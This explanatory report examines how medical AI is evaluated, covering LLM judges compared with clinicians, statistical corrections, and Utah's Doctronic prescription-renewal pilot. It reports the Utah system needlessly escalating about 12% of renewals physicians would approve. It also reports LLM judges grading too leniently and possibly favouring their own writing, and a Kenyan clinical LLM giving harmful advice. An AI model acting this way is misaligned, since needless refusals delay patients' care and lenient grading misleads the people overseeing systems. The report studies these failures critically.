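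The argument for reading more cases fails when readers' errors all bias the estimate in the same direction. In the worked example, a reader who overlooks half of the problems in unflagged records raises the estimated recall from the true 80% to 89%. With 450 cases, the confidence interval is 77% to 95%, which still contains the true value. If the same reader spends another 113 hours to reach 900 cases, the estimate is still 89% on average, but the interval narrows to 82% to 93% and no longer contains the true value.

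Readers can also see a problem where there is none, and this matters because so few unflagged patients have one. A reader who makes this mistake for 1% of the 440 patients without a problem adds four or five false misses to the 10 real ones, which lowers estimated recall to about 74%. A second reader can recheck those 14 or 15 records in under four hours. Rechecking only those records could raise the recall estimate but not lower it, so the second reader should also read some of the records that the first reader found clean.

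The team can estimate how many problems readers overlook by testing a reader on flagged patients with a confirmed problem. This is more efficient than rereading a random set of those clean records, because 150 of them would contain only about three real misses, too few for an estimate, even if the first reader had overlooked every one. The team hides the system's output, mixes 40 of the confirmed records in with the unflagged ones, and gives them to a reader who hasn't seen them. If the reader finds 32 of the 40 problems, unaided readers probably catch about 80%. The 10 misses in the worked example would then suggest 12 or 13 real ones, and a recall of about 76%. That recall figure is still likely to be an overestimate, since the problems the system caught may be easier to find than those it missed.

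The table compares four ways to spend the same 1,450 readings, assuming that the readers make no errors.

| Plan | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases | Second readings | Interval for precision | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flagged case | 1,000 | 450 | 0 | Exact | 69% to 88% |
| Sample both groups | 300 | 1,150 | 0 | 76% to 84% | 74% to 85% |
| Sample both, with some second readings | 300 | 1,000 | 150 | 76% to 84% | 73% to 86% |
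| Read every case twice | 300 | 425 | 725 | 76% to 84% | 68% to 88% |

Using 150 readings to check the readers adds only about one point to the total width of the interval for recall, while reading every case twice nearly doubles it. The third plan is therefore usually best, with the second readings divided among hidden problems, apparent misses and a random set of clean records. Reading every case twice is worth the wider interval when later studies will reuse each verdict as a reference answer, because a wrong reference answer would count against every system tested on it.

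## Can AI judges stand in for some of the expert review?

An LLM judge can do much of the work of checking whether an output matches what a clinician has already written. It is much less reliable at judging whether advice is complete, and recall depends on that judgement. A small random sample of expert reviews can correct the judge's average error, but this saves much expert time only if the judge and the experts usually agree.

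*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, but reliability varies substantially with the task, the rubric and the model.

### Setting up a judge

Researchers write a prompt that tells the judge what to grade and how to respond. The prompt usually contains a rubric, and may also include a reference answer and a few graded examples. The researchers then run the judge on outputs that experts have also graded. If the judge's grades match the experts' closely enough, the researchers use the judge to grade the rest.

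Google Research found that people grading AI health answers agreed with each other more when they used precise yes-or-no questions instead of a rating scale. An adaptive version of the yes-or-no rubric also cut grading time by more than half. Narrow questions probably help an LLM judge too, because they leave less room for interpretation.

An AI judge can agree with physicians overall and still grade one criterion badly. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. Combining the judges' verdicts helped only a little.

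### Grading whole answers or separate claims

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, compared two kinds of automatic grading on 40 written consultations at Stanford. In each consultation, a specialist had used the patient's chart to answer a physician's question. GPT-4.1 also answered each question. Three physicians then judged whether the AI's advice was consistent with the specialist's, and by majority vote they rated 20 answers "consistent" and 20 "conflicting".

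In one method, a judge read the AI's answer and the specialist's answer and gave a single verdict. In the other, a model split the AI's answer into separate claims, about 25 per case, and checked each against the specialist's answer. The AI's answer passed if the specialist's answer supported at least 80% of its claims, apparently not counting claims the specialist hadn't addressed.

The table uses two measures of agreement with the physicians' majority. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The last two rows are calculated from the reported scores.

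| | Whole answer, best judge | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.75 (0.47 to 0.90) | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.65) |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Consistent answers passed | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Conflicting answers passed | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

All five of the best judge's errors were lenient, so it rated 62.5% of the AI's answers as consistent with the specialist's, while the physicians rated 50% as consistent.

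The physicians did not agree very well either. Kappa between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, while kappa between the best judge and each physician ranged from 0.55 to 0.65. By that comparison, the judge agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. But it was the best of four models tested on only 40 cases, so its lead over the other models may be partly luck.

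Claim-by-claim checking did worse mainly because it gave every claim the same weight. The physicians said one or two claims, such as whether to start a drug, usually decided their verdict, so an answer could be right on 24 minor points and wrong on the only one that mattered. The specialists' answers also didn't address 48.9% of the AI's claims, so those claims couldn't be checked against them.

Neither method is well suited to finding omissions. Claim-by-claim checking starts from what the AI wrote, so it misses advice the AI left out. The prompt for whole answers instructed the judge to check whether both answers identified the same key issues. It also instructed the judge to reject an answer that added a treatment the specialist hadn't recommended, but it had no rule for an answer that omitted a treatment the specialist had recommended. To measure recall, researchers would have to split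 the specialist's answer into claims and look for each one in the AI's answer.

### Rubrics for each case

A rubric written for one case lists what the output should contain, so it can reveal omissions. Shah and colleagues used clinicians' rubrics for 823 recorded consultations. When an LLM used these rubrics to score the same AI-written note repeatedly, it usually gave the same score.

The choice of clinician still made a large difference. For each case, the researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how two clinicians' rubrics ranked the same ten notes. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties.

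OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case, for about $0.02 per rubric compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The table shows the range of median tau across seven versions of the software.

| | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four versions | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three versions | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

Shah and colleagues say o3 caught up because the notes had improved so much that ranking them became harder for everyone, and because o3's rubrics had become better at matching clinicians' rankings. But o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one per case, so the rubrics seem to have stayed the same while the notes changed. The same LLM also applied every rubric, which could make the rankings more alike. The results are therefore weak evidence that o3 can replace the clinicians who write rubrics.

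These rubrics also covered only how well a note recorded a consultation, and the transcript shows most of what such a note should include. For treatment advice, somebody has to decide what the patient needs before writing the rubric. (The company that makes the software funded the study.)

### Matching is easier than judging completeness

AI judges do very well when the text contains everything they need. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied how a clinician's suggestions change a model's advice on 61 published cases. The study used GPT-5.1 judges for narrow tasks, such as extracting the list of diagnoses from a response or deciding whether the response had adopted a particular suggestion. A clinician checked 200 to 500 items for each task, and every judge had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least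 0.96.

Those figures describe the judge, not the system it grades. For adopted next steps, its precision was 0.96 and its recall was 0.98.

Errors of that size would barely affect an estimate of a system's recall. Suppose experts list 1,000 recommendations that a group of patients needs, and the system makes 600 of them. A judge with the same precision and recall would correctly count 588 of the 600 and wrongly count about 25 that the system missed. The estimated recall would be 61% instead of 60%.

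The results are much worse when judges must rate completeness without such a list. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) compared three LLM judges with neurologists on advice about rare neuromuscular diseases. Both groups rated the advice on five qualities from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely the judges' average ratings followed those of two pairs of neurologists, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the ratings put the advice in the same order. One senior neurologist belongs to both pairs.

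| Quality | Senior neurologist and trainee | Two senior neurologists |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Usefulness for action | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Precision about timing | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Safety for non-specialists | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Completeness | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The first column covers 72 outputs and the second 46 or 47 scored cases. Agreement depends on which clinicians the researchers choose, but agreement on completeness is low in both columns. The judges also rated completeness too high, averaging 4.44 compared with 3.38 from the two senior neurologists.

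The AI judges' poor match with the experts on completeness may partly reflect disagreement among the experts. The two senior neurologists both rated 11 of the outputs, and the correlation between their completeness ratings was only 0.34. If specialists disagree about what a complete answer contains, no judge can match them all. A list of required advice for each case would show where they disagree and give the judge specific items to check.

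Judges can also rate output highly because it looks convincing. In the same study, they first rated verifiability without information on whether the citations were real, and gave all three systems between 4.34 and 4.59. The researchers then supplied a report on each citation from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The ratings of the two systems without verifiable citations fell to 1.38 and 1.43, while the third system's rating was 4.65.

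The report also raised the judges' agreement with one another on verifiability, from a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.09 to 0.89. But their correlation with the first pair of neurologists fell slightly, from 0.30 to 0.25. Strong agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they agree with clinicians.

### Correcting a judge with expert reviews

Suppose a judge approves 90% of 5,000 outputs. Experts grade a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those 200, the judge approves 91% and the experts approve 83%, so the judge is eight percentage points too generous. Subtracting eight points from 90% gives a corrected rate of 82%. In general:

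- corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites their paper along with later work on noisy LLM judges.

The experts' 83% is already an unbiased estimate, so adding the judge mainly narrows the confidence interval. Suppose the judge wrongly approved 16 of the 200 outputs and agreed with the experts on the rest. The 95% interval would then be about 78% to 86%, compared with 78% to 88% from the experts alone. Getting an interval that narrow without the judge would take about 365 expert reviews.

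If the judge instead wrongly approved 26 outputs and wrongly rejected 10, the corrected rate would still be 82%, but the interval would be 76% to 88%, wider than without the judge. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving an unreliable judge less weight.

With that kind of weighting and a very large number of judged outputs, the value of the expert reviews depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts':

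- equivalent number of expert reviews = number of expert reviews ÷ (1 − r²)

For example, *Beyond the Individual* (2026) compares an AI judge with physicians on 150 clinical notes from one dataset and finds correlations of 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the scoring framework. The table shows the formula's results for those correlations and for two from the rare-disease study, which are of a slightly different kind.

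| Correlation with experts | 200 expert reviews are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.12 (completeness, rare diseases) | 203 |
| 0.39 (timing, rare diseases) | 236 |
| 0.66 (lowest for clinical notes) | 354 |
| 0.86 (highest for clinical notes) | 768 |

A judge of completeness with a correlation of 0.12 would save almost no expert time, however many outputs it graded.

*Beyond the Individual* cites its correlations as support for using the judge in place of physicians in large comparisons. But a high correlation doesn't show that the scores are at the right level, since a judge that scored every answer one point higher than the physicians did would still correlate perfectly with them. Wu and colleagues also report agreement without using it to correct the judge's results. Their 40 consultations suggest subtracting 12.5 percentage points from the best judge's rate of consistent answers, give or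 take about ten.

### Why the expert sample must be random

The correction assumes that the judge's approval rate is too high by the same amount on the expert sample as on all the outputs. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 outputs concern routine patients, for whom the rate is four points too high, and the other 1,000 concern complicated patients, for whom it is 24 points too high. The overall rate is then eight points too high, and a random sample would show that error on average. The corrected rate would be 86% if the experts reviewed only outputs for routine patients, and 66% if they reviewed only those for complicated patients.

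The sample can include more complicated patients if the analysis uses sampling weights. But the researchers should not use the same 200 outputs to improve the judge's prompt. If they kept changing the prompt until the judge agreed with the experts on those outputs, its error would be smaller on them than on other outputs. Letting the experts see the judge's verdicts would also make its error look smaller, because they would anchor on the verdicts and miss some of its mistakes.

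### Using the correction for recall

An AI judge needs to be extremely accurate to improve an estimate of recall, because missed problems are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, reviewers found 10 misses in 450 of the 9,000 unflagged cases, which implied 200 misses among all 9,000, give or take about 120.

Suppose an AI judge reads all 9,000 unflagged records and reports a problem in 300. Reviewers read a sample of 450 and find 10 problems. In the same sample, the judge reports 15 problems, eight of them real, and overlooks two. It therefore overcounts by five in the sample, which scales to 100 across all 9,000 records, so the corrected total is 300 − 100 = 200 misses. The judge agrees with the reviewers on 441 of the 450 records (98%), but adding it only shrinks the margin of error from about 120 to 115, because its nine mistakes are nearly as numerous as the 10 problems in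 the sample.

If the judge had found all 10 misses and raised only two false alarms, the margin would fall to about 54. Researchers therefore learn little from high overall accuracy about whether a judge can help estimate recall. They need to know how many of the real misses it found and how many false alarms it raised.

### The NHS study's automated scorer

Normand and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare models on NHS medication reviews. The clinician in their study had graded the outputs of gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting, and the same model turned the clinician's feedback into a reference list of issues and interventions for each patient. The separate LLM judge then compared new outputs with those lists.

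An output scored 1 if neither it nor the reference list included a problem for the patient, and 0 if only one of them did. If both did, the score was the average of the F1 scores for issues and interventions. The researchers ran each of six configurations ten times, and the configuration whose outputs the clinician had reviewed ranked first.

| gpt-oss-120b setting | Overall score | Precision for issues | Recall for issues |
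|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (reviewed by the clinician) | 0.459 | 0.689 | 0.573 |
| High | 0.435 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Low | 0.426 | 0.679 | 0.477 |

The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334, and two Google models, medgemma-27b and gemma-3-27b, scored 0.239 and 0.196.

This method probably favours the reviewed model, because a real problem could enter the reference list only if that model flagged it or the clinician noticed it. If another model found a real problem that wasn't on the list, the scorer would count it as a false alarm.

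Suppose a patient has six real problems. The reviewed model flags three and the clinician adds a fourth, so the reference list has four. Another model also flags three real problems, but only one is on the list. Both models would have an F1 score of 0.67 if scored against all six problems, but when scored against the list, the reviewed model gets 0.86 and the other gets 0.29.

The list of interventions has the same weakness, since a different but equally good treatment may not match the one the clinician approved. The effect could be even larger for the 59 patients whom the clinician judged the reviewed model had been right not to flag. If the clinician missed a problem in one of them, a model that found it would score 0 for that patient.

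This possible bias affects how to read one of the study's conclusions. Normand and colleagues say the high setting did worse because it raised more false positives, and suggest that longer reasoning can lead a model to overthink. But the high setting also found more of the listed issues than the medium setting did, and some of its apparent false positives could be real problems missing from the list. If a fifth of them were, its precision would rise from 61.6% to about 69%. The same check might also raise the medium setting's precision, so only a clinician's review could show which setting was better.

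The differences between the three settings are small. The medium setting led the high one by 0.024, and each score had a standard error of about 0.016. gpt-oss-20b's lead over the Google models is much larger and probably partly real, but some of it could arise because models from the same developer tend to raise similar issues.

A fairer comparison would need a clinician to judge the unmatched issues from every model without knowing which model had raised them. Reading the records of 50 random patients at 12 minutes each would take ten hours. If the models raised 250 unmatched issues between them, judging those at a minute each would add about four hours.

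Normand and colleagues say they checked the scorer against some manually scored cases, but they don't report how closely its scores matched the manual ones. They do show that it was consistent, because when it scored the same outputs repeatedly, its scores varied about a fifth as much as the system's scores varied between runs. But if a scorer's list is incomplete, a consistent scorer will penalise correct advice missing from the list every time.

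The scorer is better suited to comparing one model's results on different versions of the same records. The researchers added a line to each record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black, and changed nothing else. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, respectively. Any advantage from the reference lists would apply about equally to all three versions, so it shouldn't affect the comparison much.

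### The case for judges, and the case against

The best argument for AI judges is that they allow tests that would take clinicians too long. Running each of six configurations ten times produces 60 outputs per patient, which would take a clinician 15 hours to grade at 15 minutes each. A judge can also apply the same rubric to next year's version of the system, when the original reviewers may no longer be available.

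Evidence also suggests that AI judges can reach the same broad conclusions as physicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) introduces PrecepTron, a judge trained on physicians' scores, together with a benchmark of 9,217 such scores across six clinical tasks. On real emergency cases, PrecepTron agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies in which physicians had done the grading.

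The same paper describes adapting a small judge to a task using 93 scored responses. Scoring that many takes a modest amount of expert time, but the responses came from just two cases. A judge could learn how strictly to grade those cases and still misgrade responses about a patient with different problems. Reproducing a study's main findings is also easier than getting each verdict right, because errors that affect all the systems equally don't change their ranking.

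The most serious argument against AI judges is that their errors tend to go in the same direction. If a judge can't detect a particular drug interaction, it will miss that interaction in every output it grades. The system being graded may have the same weakness, in which case the judge would approve the outputs that most need an expert's attention.

A judge may also favour its own writing, which Kocaman and colleagues give as a reason for using physicians instead. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four model families to grade AI-written reports on rare diseases, to limit the influence of any one model. But one of the judges, GPT-5.4, also powers the most capable version of the system being tested. Averaging the four judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's bias towards its own writing, but it can't remove a mistake that all four make.

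## How are outputs chosen for review once a system treats real patients?

Once an AI system is treating patients, clinicians can't keep grading every case. Health services may review the first cases, a random sample, the cases the system passes to a clinician, or the cases that lead to a complaint. A pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah uses all four. Only the random sample can keep giving an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it easily misses rare and dangerous errors.

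### The Utah pilot

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs the system, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises it under a law that lets the office waive rules temporarily. The launch announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), justifies the pilot on the grounds that renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity and delays can leave patients without their medicine.

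A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives.

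The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. All parties signed the contract in October 2025, although its title includes the word "Draft".

| Phase | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every AI renewal decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
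| 2 | Every AI renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the contract requires physicians to review every case.

### Does 250 mean patients or prescriptions?

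Reports also differ on what the number 250 counts. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, describes 250 patients, as does the signed contract. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each drug class.

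According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The current threshold is based on prescriptions in each group, whereas the threshold in the contract as signed is based on patients.

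The new rule is much stricter for uncommon drugs. If 3% of requests were for blood thinners, the first 250 requests would include only seven or eight for these drugs. Physicians could find no errors in those few requests even if the system got a quarter of all blood thinner requests wrong. With nine groups, roughly the number of classes on the contract's drug list, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before release.

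### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered 31% overly cautious.

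Physicians reviewed both groups, so these percentages are enough to estimate recall, which is possible in few audits. The table converts the percentages into counts per 1,000 requests.

| | Physician saw a reason not to renew automatically | Physician would have renewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| System recommended renewal | 65 | 655 | 720 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |

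If escalations count as flags, the system's precision was 69% (193 of 280) and its recall was 75% (193 of 258). The system therefore recommended renewal for a quarter of the requests that a physician would have held back.

A renewal held back for a laboratory result wasn't necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then on a published risk scale, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, so the company supplied both the verdicts and the risk ratings.

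The physicians also based their verdicts on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the system didn't ask, the recommendation wouldn't account for the ulcer and the reviewer wouldn't know about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's health record. The office later listed better access to records among its improvements to the pilot.

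### Where the 97% comes from

The state also reported that physicians found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. To get this figure, a second physician reviewed the 9% that the first had not approved and considered about two-thirds of them appropriate. The approval rate could not fall because only unapproved renewals were rechecked.

The 97% is the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians would approve. Of every 100 renewals, the first physicians held back nine, and the second physicians held back three of those nine. If the second physicians would also hold back nine of every 100 overall, they would hold back six of the 91 that the first had approved. Both physicians would then approve only 85 of the 100.

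If the figure is 97% rather than 91%, the system wrongly recommended 22 renewals per 1,000 requests instead of 65, and its recall is 90% instead of 75%. The 91% better summarizes how often one physician agrees with the system's recommendations to renew.

According to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Testing that claim requires two physicians to review the same random set of requests independently. If only unapproved renewals received second opinions, physicians would seem to disagree more often than they do across all requests, because unapproved renewals are the most open to dispute.

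### What the refused renewals revealed

The system escalated 87 (about 12%) of the 742 requests that a physician would have renewed. Those patients had to wait for a physician, which partly defeats the purpose of the pilot. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could save many patients a wait, but the system would probably also approve some requests that should have gone to a physician. If tuning eliminated all 87 needless escalations and a tenth of the 193 justified ones, the system would recommend renewal for 83% of requests instead of 72%, and its recall would fall from 75% to 67%.

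### What 250 cases without an error could rule out

If 250 renewals contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. Another 1,000 without an error would lower that limit to 0.24%. Utah's results can't support limits this low because the first physicians to review the renewals judged some of them to be errors.

Doctronic's contract lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Legion Health's similar pilot for psychiatric medicines requires physician agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

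The first of these allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would be far too low to pass, although the two systems handle different drugs and the physicians may have judged them differently.

### The argument over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach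 ulcer since the last prescription.

The state refused the next day. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic also pointed to physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase. These are good answers for phase one, but they don't resolve the board's objection to later phases, when patients would receive renewals before any physician had looked at them.

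In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates alone can't establish that the system is safe to work independently. It asked for an evaluation of whether the system misses important problems and whether it wrongly approves or refuses renewals. Physicians can check part of this in phase one because they see both the approvals and the escalations, but they can't check for problems that are missing from the information they are given.

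Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main evidence at that point was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which compared the system's diagnoses and treatment plans with clinicians'. The study is weak evidence about renewals, where the main question is whether a long-standing prescription is still safe.

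The state has since set up a working group with the board and started an independent evaluation, which the original plan lacked, as Mello's commentary had noted. It also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, for headaches. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still checking every renewal before release. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and in answers published late that month, the state said that any continuation would be the office's decision and not automatic.

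### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Reviewing records can reveal harmful advice that nobody has complained about. Agweyu and colleagues evaluated an LLM that advised clinicians through the electronic records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). Clinicians' final notes included 67 of these recommendations.

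The advice followed local guidelines in all but 14 encounters. An audit that checked only for agreement with guidelines would therefore have passed at least 101 of the 115 encounters with harmful advice.

The tool also helped. In 118 encounters (8.0%), the final notes fully removed a risk that had been present in the clinician's first version. (The abstract also gives this as 12.1% of the encounters in which clinicians changed their notes. But they changed 552, and 118 is 21% of those, so the figures don't fit together.)

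A larger study in Nairobi had more favourable results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, an LLM tool that warns of possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers also found no patient-safety reports in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

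Both findings can be true because the studies counted different things. Agweyu and colleagues counted harmful advice, whether or not the clinician followed it. The Nairobi ratings counted errors in the care patients received, so harmful advice that a clinician ignored would not appear. If the tool caused some errors and prevented more, the ratings would show only the net improvement.

The safety reports are much weaker evidence than the ratings, because a report exists only if somebody noticed the harm and connected it with the visit. If clinicians had the tool in half of the 39,849 visits, and harmful advice reached their notes as often as in the 16 clinics (67 of 1,469), about 900 visits would have been affected. Many of those patients might have recovered anyway or gone elsewhere for care. The tools and clinics may have differed too much for this to be a real estimate, but it shows how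 much harm could go unreported.

Random selection means the Nairobi error rates should apply to all visits in the study. The 7.8% would apply to all encounters at the 16 clinics only if the 1,469 records were similarly representative.

### What each selection rule can reveal

| Cases reviewed | Errors the review can reveal | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The first cases | Wrong renewals and needless escalations at launch | Problems that develop later |
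| A random share | Common errors, including those nobody noticed | Most instances of a rare error |
| Cases the system escalated | Needless escalations | Wrong renewals |
| Complaints and incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Unnoticed harm |

The first patients to use a service may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones. Most are also renewing through the system for the first time, whereas the board worried mainly about patients who renew repeatedly without an assessment. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle describes repeat use as "off the charts", so this risk could grow just as physicians move to lighter review.

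Reviewing a random share of outputs avoids these problems because the sample covers whoever is using the system at the time, but it often misses rare errors. Suppose a system renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000. A 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the month's two errors, so reviewers would find one about every five months, or every ten months with a 5% sample.

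It is better to review every case that matches a known danger than to rely on a sample. For example, Doctronic's drug list includes diltiazem, which can worsen heart failure. Patients with heart failure who took diltiazem were so rare in the NHS medication study that a monthly sample would hardly ever include one. A simple search could find all such renewals so that a physician can review them.

Reviewing the cases a system escalates takes little extra time, since a physician has to deal with them anyway, but these cases contain none of the problems the system failed to detect. A falling escalation rate could therefore mean that the system has become less cautious but no more accurate. Escalations by pharmacists and patients are more informative because they can expose renewals that the system wrongly approved. Pharmacists in Utah can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a physician.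 They may notice a clash with another medicine, but are less likely to know about an overdue blood test.

Complaints are the fastest way to learn about some serious failures, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Utah had received no reports of serious incidents after about three months. If only one in 20 harmful renewals led to a report, 1,000 renewals without a report would still be compatible with a harm rate of up to about 6%.

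Auditors should also keep complaints separate when they calculate an error rate. If they find two errors in 100 random renewals and then add five complaints that all prove justified, the combined rate is 6.7% instead of 2%.

Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems also diagnose and treat patients, combine the rules more carefully. In the final stage, physicians review at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. A severe event returns the system to full physician review. The sample can provide the error rate, and the reports help limit the harm from errors the sample misses.

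### What a model update does to earlier reviews

A review is direct evidence only about the version of the system that produced the outputs. If a company changes the model after 200 error-free cases and physicians then find no errors in 50 more, only those 50 are direct evidence about the new version. The upper limit on its error rate is about 6%, not the 1.2% that all 250 cases would suggest.

Mello warned that a company may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it first faced, TechTarget reports. Doctronic's contract allows for regular updates to clinical guidelines and for training on patients' outcomes. A change that made the system escalate less often would matter especially, because the five-month results describe the more cautious version. Adding new types of drug raises a similar problem, since earlier reviews contain no cases of them. Utah's separate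 count for each group of medicines helps with new drugs, but not with a new model that handles existing drugs differently.

After an update, the company can reuse earlier reviews by running the new version on the stored cases and comparing its decisions with the physicians' verdicts. This takes no new reviewer time if the verdicts are about the patient and not just the old output. The comparison would quickly show whether the new version approves renewals that physicians had held back.

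But stored cases test only the decision, not the conversation that led to it. A new version might ask questions that the patient in the old transcript never answered. It might also stop asking about bleeding, yet still make the right decision on a stored case because the old version had asked. Physicians therefore need to review some new conversations after each important update, and to do so before release if a mistake could cause serious harm.
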